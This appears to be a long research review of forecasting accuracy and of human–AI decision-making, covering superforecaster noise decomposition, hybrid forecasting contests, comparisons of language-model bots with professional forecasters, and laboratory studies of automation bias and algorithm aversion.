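An institution that adds a reviewer hopes to gain information, but it also takes on any noise in the reviewer's judgments. Satopää and colleagues developed a model to measure bias, information and noise separately, and applied it to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts.

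The game with two coin tosses shows how noise can cancel out information. A forecaster who knows nothing and always gives a 25% chance of two heads has an average Brier score of 0.188. A second forecaster, who hears the first toss and says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, scores 0.125. A third hears one toss from the game and one unrelated toss, but believes both are from the game. This forecaster says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise, and scores 0.25, which is worse than the first forecaster's score despite having as much real information as the second.

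For real events, the model adds up all the evidence for and against an event on a single hidden scale, and the event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster reads that total imperfectly:

- Bias is how far the readings are too high or too low on average.
- Information is the covariance between the readings and the true total, from 0 for none to 1 for complete knowledge.
- Noise is the variance of the readings minus that covariance. It is the part of their movement that has nothing to do with the outcome.

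Satopää and colleagues estimated these quantities from forecasts made 30 days before each question was resolved. They then calculated how much the Brier score would improve if one group's bias, information and noise changed to another's. The result depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged over all six orders. The table shows each improvement as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score, and the last column gives the part of the total improvement that came from lower noise.

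| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| From trained teams to superforecasters | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
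| From untrained individuals to superforecasters | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

Noise reduction accounted for the largest share of every gain, although the project had designed the training to reduce bias. Better information never accounted for much more than a fifth. The superforecasters knew more than other people, but more of their advantage came from having less noise in their forecasts.

"Noise" in this model includes overconfidence, because random errors make forecasts too extreme. A formula that moves forecasts towards the historical average could remove some of it. The noise term could also absorb patterns that the model fails to describe, though Satopää and colleagues tested the model on simulated data and recovered the true values fairly well.

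By their estimates, about a quarter of the variation in untrained individuals' readings tracked the outcome, compared with about two thirds for superforecasters. As a rough guide, a reviewer like the typical untrained volunteer would therefore add about three times as much noise as information. Giving such a person's judgment a small weight could still improve a model's forecast, but letting it replace the forecast would be risky.

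Averaging several reviewers' judgments would reduce the scatter. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing scatter, while more complex methods such as prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information.

### Judging a forecast by its written reasons

A supervisor who cannot wait for outcomes may ask reviewers to explain their changes, and accept the changes that are explained well. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such explanations reveal. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o score 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project, half of them no longer than 35 words. It scored each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies, oversimplifying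 and expressing extreme confidence. Each pattern got 0 if absent, 1 if the evidence was mixed and 2 if clearly present. The researchers then used a regression to combine the scores into a single measure of quality, which they tested on explanations they had not used to fit it.

The measure's correlation with accuracy was only 0.19 for single forecasts (about 4% of the variation), but 0.51 for forecasters with at least ten explanations in a season (about 26%). Luck explains much of the difference. A well-judged forecast of 10% will still look bad one time in ten, but such bad luck tends to average out over a season.

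The measure was better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. When the researchers sorted the explanations into nine groups by quality, forecast accuracy rose steeply from the worst group to the third worst and only slightly after that.

Karvetski and colleagues compared the measure with other ways of predicting accuracy, using people who had forecast in two consecutive seasons. The table gives the average correlations with accuracy in the later season.

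| Predictor | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Making smaller updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Quality of written reasons | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Length of written reasons | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Past accuracy was clearly the best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy. The measure of seasonal accuracy also gave higher scores to people who answered more questions, so part of the 0.70 may reflect steady effort. For single forecasts, the written reasons predicted accuracy slightly better than past accuracy did, but nothing predicted it well.

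Human readers at first seemed to predict accuracy less well than the automated measure. Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness, and their average ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the automated measure. The raters preferred long explanations. The square root of the word count correlated with their ratings at 0.62, but had almost no relation to accuracy. The raters also agreed poorly with each other, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two raters.

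This comparison was unfair to the human raters because only GPT-4o was shown the probability that went with each explanation. Whether the reasons matched the probability was one of the strongest signs of accuracy. GPT-4o's training data might also have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, so the researchers repeated the test on questions resolved in 2025, after that data ended. On these questions, human ratings were slightly better for single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16), but the automated measure was better for forecasters (0.46 against 0.33). The human raters again favoured longer explanations.

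Neither result suggests that a supervisor could reliably approve or reject individual overrides by reading the reasons for them. The forecasters also had little incentive to write for the scoring system. If an institution rewarded high scores, its staff might learn to use phrases that score well without forecasting any better.

### Choosing reviewers

These results support choosing reviewers by their record. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged only the forecasts of people with the best past accuracy, or the best reasoning across many explanations, the average tended to be more accurate. Choosing the forecasts with the best individual explanations improved accuracy little.

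It takes many questions to tell a better forecaster from a lucky one. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 50%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.25, but the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.18. It takes about 84 independent questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. Atanasov (2023) writes that reliable scores may require several months or more than 100 questions that resolve soon.

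Institutions without such records can use weaker signs of forecasting skill. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers 743 participants in the tournament and reports that more accurate forecasters scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. The strongest behavioural sign was frequent updating. The tournament did not directly test whether job titles or years of service predict accuracy, but in Leli and Filskov's experiment, experienced clinicians were no better than inexperienced ones when they worked without the formula.

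It would be better to choose reviewers by whether their past changes improved the model's outputs than by their forecasting record. A reviewer has to recognise when the model is wrong, and someone can forecast well by making much the same judgments as the model. Overrides are rarer than forecasts, so a record of overrides takes longer to build, and a forecasting record may have to serve in the meantime.

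A rule that lets reviewers override a model whenever they feel certain would also let through many mistakes. When the project's volunteers gave a forecast of 100% in the first fifth of a question's open period, they were right only about 70% of the time. In the last fifth, they were right about 90% of the time.

### Limits of the tournament evidence

Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days in the first two years. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) gives the usual range as a few weeks to several months. Someone who is good at forecasting elections three months ahead may be no better than others at judging whether an alliance will last ten years. Tournament questions also need clear outcomes, whereas a reviewer may have to judge something vaguer, such as whether a family is coping.

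The participants were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree who completed about two hours of tests before they could start. In the first two years, 83% were men and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate education. Random assignment makes the comparisons between groups fair, but staff who are required to attend training may gain less from it than people who joined a forecasting contest for fun.

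They also got feedback that most reviewers never get. A loan officer who rejects an applicant, for example, never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Tournament participants learned their Brier scores, and leader boards showed the best forecasters in each group. Mellers and colleagues compare the participants' good calibration with that of weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who also learn quickly and repeatedly whether they were right.

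Competition may have distorted some forecasts. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting their honest probabilities, but one who wants to come first may prefer to gamble. Lowering a sincere 5% to 0.5% improves the score a little each time the event does not happen and worsens it by more the few times it does. Superforecasters' forecasts became too low on average shortly before questions closed, and Satopää and colleagues suspect that this kind of gambling was the reason.

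The project's experiments compared people with other people and not with a model alone, so they cannot show whether even the best forecasters would have improved on a model.

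## Forecasting contests in which people work with or against machines

IARPA, which ran the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, later ran another to test whether people forecast better with machines than without them. More recent contests have compared professional forecasters with machines, and by 2026 the best machines forecast almost as well as the professionals.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

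In the second trial of IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months in 2019, on subjects such as politics, oil prices, flu and earthquakes. They were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned $20 a week for at least five forecasts. Of these workers, 547 used SAGE, a system that brought in machine forecasts at two stages (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023, *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*).

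SAGE first looked for a published data series that matched the question, such as a country's interest rate, and projected it forward with a statistical formula. Some users saw this machine forecast on a chart before they gave their own probabilities. SAGE then combined all the users' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and added the machine forecast. In the most accurate version, a machine forecast counted the same as eight people of average skill on questions with a data series, and the same as four on other questions.

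The other 538 people used a separate platform without charts or machine forecasts. The best method of combining their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.170, while SAGE's best method scored 0.153, about 10% lower. (These figures are half the published ones, which use a scale from 0 to 2.)

Machine forecasts probably account for only part of this gain. SAGE's best method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues found that applying SAGE's formula to the control group's forecasts produced 31% of the gain. Adding the SAGE users' forecasts raised this to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts produced the remaining 3%.

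Seeing the machine forecasts may have improved the SAGE users' own forecasts. On questions where the strongest machine model was available, combined forecasts from people who could see machine forecasts were 6% more accurate than those from people who could not. Adding machine forecasts to the combination improved the score by another 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

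The researchers also randomly assigned SAGE users to see different amounts of information. The table gives their scores in standard deviations from the average for each question, and lower scores are better.

| What people saw | Median score | Score reached by the best quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No charts or machine forecasts (separate platform) | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts of past data | −0.156 | −0.472 |
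| Charts and a machine forecast | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts and machine forecasts they could adjust | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The best quarter of those who saw a machine forecast did better than the best quarter of the control group, and the gap was wider on questions with charts (−0.618 against −0.545). The median user did worse than the median member of the control group, with or without a machine forecast. But the skilled forecasters were identified by their scores in the same contest. Scores also varied more among people who saw a machine forecast, and their mean score was slightly worse than the control group's, so the machine forecast may have made some of them much less accurate.

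People rarely used the tools for adjusting the machine forecast. The researchers had added them because earlier experiments suggested that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can change its output.

The paper does not report how the hybrid compared with machines alone, a baseline that matters for human review. On the 153 questions where it compares machines with people, an average of two simple statistical formulas beat a plain average of human forecasts but did slightly worse than the best weighted combination of those forecasts. Machines could not have replaced people anyway, because more than half of the competition's questions had no clear data series. The hybrid beat people alone, which is some evidence that people and machines complement each other, though the larger crowd weakens that evidence.

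Conditions were good for combining the human and machine forecasts. Their accuracy on a question correlated at only 0.3, and some of the machines' worst forecasts came from faulty data, such as a source that had altered its historical figures. But the researchers found such errors hard to identify without laboriously rebuilding the data series from its source, which a user who sees only the forecast cannot do.

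They also looked for a rule for deciding in advance when to trust the machine. No feature of the questions or the data clearly predicted whether people or machines would do better. Late in the contest, a machine-learning program had modest success at picking out forecasts that were worse than an even guess. Given one such forecast and one better one, it would rank them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 60% for identifying machine forecasts that would beat the human combination.

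The clearest practical benefit was that the same people could cover more questions. As the researchers deleted more of the human forecasts, the combination that included machine forecasts lost less accuracy than the one without them. This matters to an agency with more questions than analysts, even if machine forecasts add little to questions that many people have already forecast.

### How the machines compare now

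SAGE's formulas mostly extended a series of numbers, but forecasting systems built on language models can read the news and attempt any question that people can. Since 2024 the forecasting website Metaculus has run contests between such systems, which it calls bots, and ten professional forecasters. It uses each team's median forecast on most questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

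The bots' head-to-head score depends on how much probability the bots and the professionals each gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for professionals? |
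| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap showed no sign of closing until mid-2025, then almost disappeared within a year. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, so the difference is not evidence that either team is better. The best individual forecasters are still mostly human. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer.

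Adding more bots to the team made its forecasts worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, far below the ten best. According to Metaculus, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well in the spring contest, but accuracy fell as teams grew to include weaker bots. Pooling forecasts therefore doesn't remove the need to choose good forecasters, whether bots or people.

ForecastBench, the source of the forecasts in which GPT-5's errors correlated strongly with people's, also compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.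 These questions often concern one-off events, so they are harder to answer from past data alone.

However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from those the newest systems answered. It adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but warns that this comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

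Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments support its point about teams. Its other evidence quickly became outdated, including its July statement that Metaculus's professionals led the bots "by a large margin" in every contest.

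People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places on August 20, 2026. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds such bots, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won the cup. A single contest can reward luck, especially when many forecasters enter, so the comparison between Metaculus's two teams is better evidence of average skill.

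All of these contests compare machines with unusually good forecasters. A typical loan officer or duty analyst has no record of forecasting that well and would more often do worse than the machine. Their review might still help if they make different mistakes from the machine's.

### Adding the best person to the best model

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared forecasts by language models and people for 30 American technology projects raising money on Kickstarter. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. The models compared descriptions of every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and the researchers turned each model's choices into a ranking. They gave the same descriptions to 346 managers, who compared pairs online, and to three investors with business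 degrees, who ranked all the projects under supervision and without any technology.

The researchers then correlated each ranking with the amounts raised, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, better than the investor alone but worse than the model alone.

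Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a firm adds human judgment to a better model and makes the result worse. The three correlations imply that the investor's and the model's rankings correlated at about 0.58 with each other. Even if the firm had given the investor less weight than the model, the best possible weights would have left accuracy at about 0.74, because most of what the investor knew was already in the model's ranking. Equal weighting would have beaten the model only if the two rankings had correlated at less than about 0.29.

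Combining two strong models gave the best result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71 alone, scored 0.77 together, though the gain over Gemini alone was not statistically significant. An institution that wants a second opinion could therefore try another model before hiring a reviewer, at least for this kind of task.

The baseline is also demanding, because the researchers picked the best of about 20 models after seeing the results, whereas a firm has to choose its model beforehand. When they repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' accuracy rankings in the two tests correlated at only 0.54, so luck probably explains some of Gemini's lead, and some of the best investor's as well.

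The result also depends on how the firm uses the ranking. An investor who can fund only five projects cares little about the order of the others. The five that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's five raised 50% as much. Five chosen at random would have raised about 19%. By this measure the managers did about as well as several of the strongest models, despite ranking the projects poorly overall. The researchers did not report how well people and models combined would have picked the top five.

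The researchers combined rankings that people and models had made separately, so nobody reviewed a model's output. Both worked from the same standard descriptions, which gave the people no extra information. An investor who knew that a project's founder had failed to deliver a previous product might have added something useful. In this experiment, combining human judgment of the same facts with a much stronger model's did not improve on the model alone.

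Metaculus's professionals and bots are much more evenly matched, so averaging their forecasts should be safer. Metaculus did not report how such an average would have scored in spring 2026, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Judging from the confidence interval, the two teams' scores on a single question typically differed by about 18 points. An average of two probabilities always scores at least as well as the average of their separate scores, but with differences of this size it scores only about 0.4 points better.

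The average would therefore have scored about 0.2 points below the professionals and 1 point above the bots, and 99 questions are far too few to detect either difference. Ten professionals would have added very little to the ten best bots, even though the professionals were at least as accurate. The result could differ in a test on the actual forecasts, particularly one that used a better formula than a plain average. But the estimate agrees with Byun and Wilder's result for GPT-5 on ForecastBench.

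The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones. The contest had only 21 numerical questions with a continuous range of answers and nine multiple-choice ones, and Metaculus warns against relying on the pattern, so it is a weak basis for an institution to decide which questions to give to people.

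### People who forecast with a model's help

Early experiments tested whether language-model assistants helped people forecast better. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people who could consult an assistant built on GPT-4 forecast more accurately than a control group. Language models were then still well behind the best human forecasters, so helping people was the obvious use for them. Some systems now match those forecasters, so the model alone is a harder baseline to beat than a control group of people.

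*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot study in which students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three but entered individual forecasts. Each team answered ten questions from a pool of 30 on Polymarket, a prediction market, about events between November 2025 and January 2026. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 had access to one of four language models. The models also answered all 30 questions by themselves.

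Afterwards, Ming sorted the participants with AI into three groups, using notes on how they had worked. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. "Validators" made a guess, then used the model to check it. "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with the model. The table gives average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecasts | People | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
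| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone (average of four) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The Validators did much worse than the models and worse than people without AI. They would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, so they must have been confident about many wrong answers. Ming suggests they used the model to strengthen their original opinion rather than to challenge it.

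The Validators group had only nine people, so this result justifies a larger experiment but is too weak to base a procedure on. The group's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.206 to 0.427. Because people worked in teams of three, the nine may also reflect only a few independent conversations. Nobody assigned them to this way of working; they were sorted after the event. People who hold on to a bad first guess may be poor forecasters however they use a model, so this sorting makes it easy to mistake a consequence of poor judgment for its cause.

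The Cyborgs' good result has the same weaknesses. They scored better than each of the four models, but their advantage over the models' average was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and on average they scored slightly worse than the market price. Ming also notes that scores varied little within most groups, which exaggerates some of the differences between groups. Such small variation is surprising because teams answered different sets of ten questions, and it is another reason to wait for the larger replication Ming is preparing.

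The difference is smaller in a comparison that does not depend on the sorting. The 42 people with access to AI averaged about 0.136, slightly better than the 35 without it but much worse than the models alone. Even the Automators did worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071.

Validators also began with their own guess and then consulted the model about it, whereas reviewers usually start from the model's output. The pilot is therefore weak evidence on whether a hospital should have its doctors check an AI's diagnosis. But it suggests that asking people to "check with the AI" may not protect them from their own mistakes.

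### When a machine adjusts someone else's number

A prediction market price resembles the output of an opaque model. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability, but it comes without reasons. A language model that sees the price before giving its own forecast is like an analyst reviewing a model's output, and can make the same mistakes.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd. Both models became more accurate, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still, so the models had not given the human forecast the right weight.

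In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test with a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They gave it 76 ForecastBench questions from forecasting platforms and markets, with and without the market price, and with and without news search.

| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| System without news or price | 0.116 |
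| System with price but no news | 0.103 |
| System with news but no price | 0.085 |
| System with news and price | 0.075 |

The system improved considerably on the price when it had news, but its adjustments made the price worse when it had none. Its reasoning methods were much the same in both cases, so the difference came from having information to add to the price.

Some of the improvement may be easy to get. ForecastBench fixes the price it shows ten days before forecasts are due, so a forecaster can beat that price by reading ten more days of news. Alur and colleagues also ran the test after the events had happened. They blocked later information but estimate that about 1.65% of search results still revealed some of it.

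They then tested the system on a harder set of 322 questions from a market with heavier trading, making forecasts at five dates for each. The system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, so replacing the price with the system's forecast would have reduced accuracy. But a combination of the two was more accurate than either, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price lacked.

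Most systems on ForecastBench are less accurate than market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market prices on the same questions and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. Because a few of so many forecasters will beat the price by luck, Dominus adjusted for the number of tests, and after that none were significantly more accurate.

Outside teams do not say whether their systems used the price, so ForecastBench's own models provide a cleaner comparison. The benchmark ran them on identical questions with and without the price. Dominus's figures, converted back to Brier scores, are about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it, while repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085. The models forecast much better when they saw the price, but they lost some of that benefit by departing from it.

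A system can also do well by repeating the market prices it is given almost unchanged. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Such a system may score nearly as well as the market, but its score is little evidence of how well it would forecast where no market exists. An intelligence agency that relied on its ranking could find that it forecasts much worse than expected on those questions.

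The superforecasters' median forecast and Cassi AI's system came closest to beating the market price. In the Dominus analysis, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 questions, compared with 0.100 for a more recent market price than the one they had seen. Both entries' results would be statistically significant if each were the only test (p = 0.017 for the superforecasters and 0.004 for Cassi). Dominus argues that it is fair to treat each as the only test because other people had singled out these two forecasters beforehand.

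The superforecasters' result is some of the best evidence that people can improve on a good estimate whose origins they cannot inspect. Their explanations show that they used the price. One wrote that the current figure of 36% seemed about right, and another moved towards a crowd that was more confident. Skill seems to matter too. On the 76 questions that Alur and colleagues used, the superforecasters' median forecast scored better than the price (0.074 against 0.096, where lower is better), but the general public's median forecast scored worse, at 0.104, although the public was given the same prices.

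But the superforecasters' number for each question was the median of about eight people's forecasts, which removed much of their individual noise. A single reviewer would probably do worse. Some of the prices also came from platforms with little trading, and may have been easier to beat than those on the busier market where Alur and colleagues' system fell behind.

In Dominus's analysis, forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%, and worse when it was close to 0% or 100%, so changes may be least risky near 50%. About half of the questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and a reviewer who left those alone would have had about half as many to examine. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on new questions, and a reviewer who followed it would miss any near-certain price that was badly wrong.

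The evidence in favour of people is weaker for busier markets. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, partly because it relied on market prices. The company says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low nineties. The cut came, but moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.006, and there are too few such meetings each year to show whether the superforecasters knew more than traders or were just more willing to be certain.

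## Laboratory experiments in which people see a model's answer

The superforecasters who improved on market prices decided when to depart from them. Researchers have more control in laboratory experiments, where they randomly choose who sees a model's answer and usually know the correct answer. They can therefore measure whether seeing the model's answer helps, and change one thing at a time to find out why.

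### What the experiments found on average

The main evidence is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Many tested several set-ups or used several measures, so there are 370 comparisons in total.

Some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted every result into an effect size, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If participants' accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect size of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

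| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of person and AI | People with AI, compared with people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| People stronger than AI | +0.46 | (same comparison) |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 | – |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | – |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The 95% confidence interval for that loss is 0.07 to 0.39, so the loss is probably real but may be small.

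The experiments in which the AI outperformed people working alone matter most to an institution that adds a reviewer to a model, because its model is often at least as accurate as its staff. In those experiments, people with AI beat people alone by 0.74 and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Roughly speaking, seeing the AI's answers closed a little over half of the gap between people and the AI, and accepting every answer would have closed all of it.

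Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. But the pattern could arise even if everyone judged this equally well. For example, when people disagree with an AI on yes-or-no questions, they might keep their own answer in 80% of the cases where they are right and 50% of those where they are wrong. If they are right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will get 792 of 1,000 questions right, slightly fewer than the AI's 800. If the two accuracies are swapped, the same habits produce 822 right answers, more than either gets alone. Favouring one's own answers therefore lowers accuracy when the AI is better and raises it when the AI is worse.

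The average is a poor guide to any one application because the results varied far more than chance would explain. About 85% of the comparisons came from tasks where people chose between given options, and in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This setup resembles the review of a verdict or a risk score. The better result for creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant.

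The models were also old. Most were simple classifiers, and few experiments used anything like a current language model. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, on generative AI, drew on almost entirely different experiments but again found that people and models together fell short of the better partner alone (by 0.35, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the update is not evidence that the shortfall has grown, but the shortfall persists. Better models would not necessarily remove it, because they give people better help but also raise the score people have to beat.

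In the update, people and AI did better when they divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. This fits the theory, since each can then do what it is better at. But experiments with divided work may differ from the others in many ways, and AI agents extracted the data with only limited checks by the researchers, so the finding needs a direct test.

### Accepting wrong answers

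A suggested answer can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed that this can strongly affect trained professionals. They asked 27 radiologists to rate on a standard scale how suspicious each mammogram looked, and gave them a suggested rating from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

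The last column of the table combines the published figures into a rough overall accuracy for those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| Accepting every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

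Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better, but they still misrated more than half of those mammograms. The figures compare accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, but do not show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly unaided, so some of the gap may exist because those images were harder.

All three groups also gave the wrong rating to nearly a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right. The very experienced radiologists corrected about five or six wrong suggestions and replaced about five right ones with wrong ratings, so they were about as accurate as the supposed AI. The inexperienced radiologists corrected two or three wrong suggestions and replaced about six right ones with wrong ratings. They accepted too many wrong suggestions and also rejected right ones, and a warning against automation bias would have addressed only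 the first problem.

People may also look less carefully when a model is usually right, so improving the model can make its reviewers less useful. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with an AI's help. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI examined the applications less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

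Falling override rates are hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) reports that radiologists at one hospital system initially rejected 30% of the blood clots in the lung that an AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have been checking less.

### Rejecting right answers

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion. In several of them, participants used admissions data to forecast how well business students would do, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants first saw how the model's practice forecasts turned out. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Participants who had seen the model make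 mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform people.

If an institution tells reviewers about every case in which the model failed, but never how their own overrides turned out, they may come to distrust a model that is more accurate than they are. However, Dietvorst and his colleagues asked participants for a single choice covering all later forecasts. Someone who refuses to hand over every decision may still accept most of a model's outputs when reviewing them one at a time.

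*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with Dietvorst's results, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes and could use their own forecasts instead, while Logg and colleagues mainly compared two sources of outside advice. A reviewer of model outputs is more like Dietvorst's participants. Logg and colleagues also found that professional forecasters followed the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

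### Giving the answer the wrong weight

People can trust a model, take its output into account and still gain nothing from it. In the most informative experiment on this, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of several findings, sometimes with access to an AI's probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

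Having radiologists review the AI's answers should have worked well here. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. Combining its probability with a radiologist's own in a formula raised this to 88%, so the radiologists had information that the AI lacked. Part of that information was the clinical history, which reduced their average error by 4%.

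Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Accuracy improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and fell when it gave a middling one. Accuracy also improved when radiologists would otherwise have been unsure, and fell when they would have been confident, usually correctly, that there was nothing to find.

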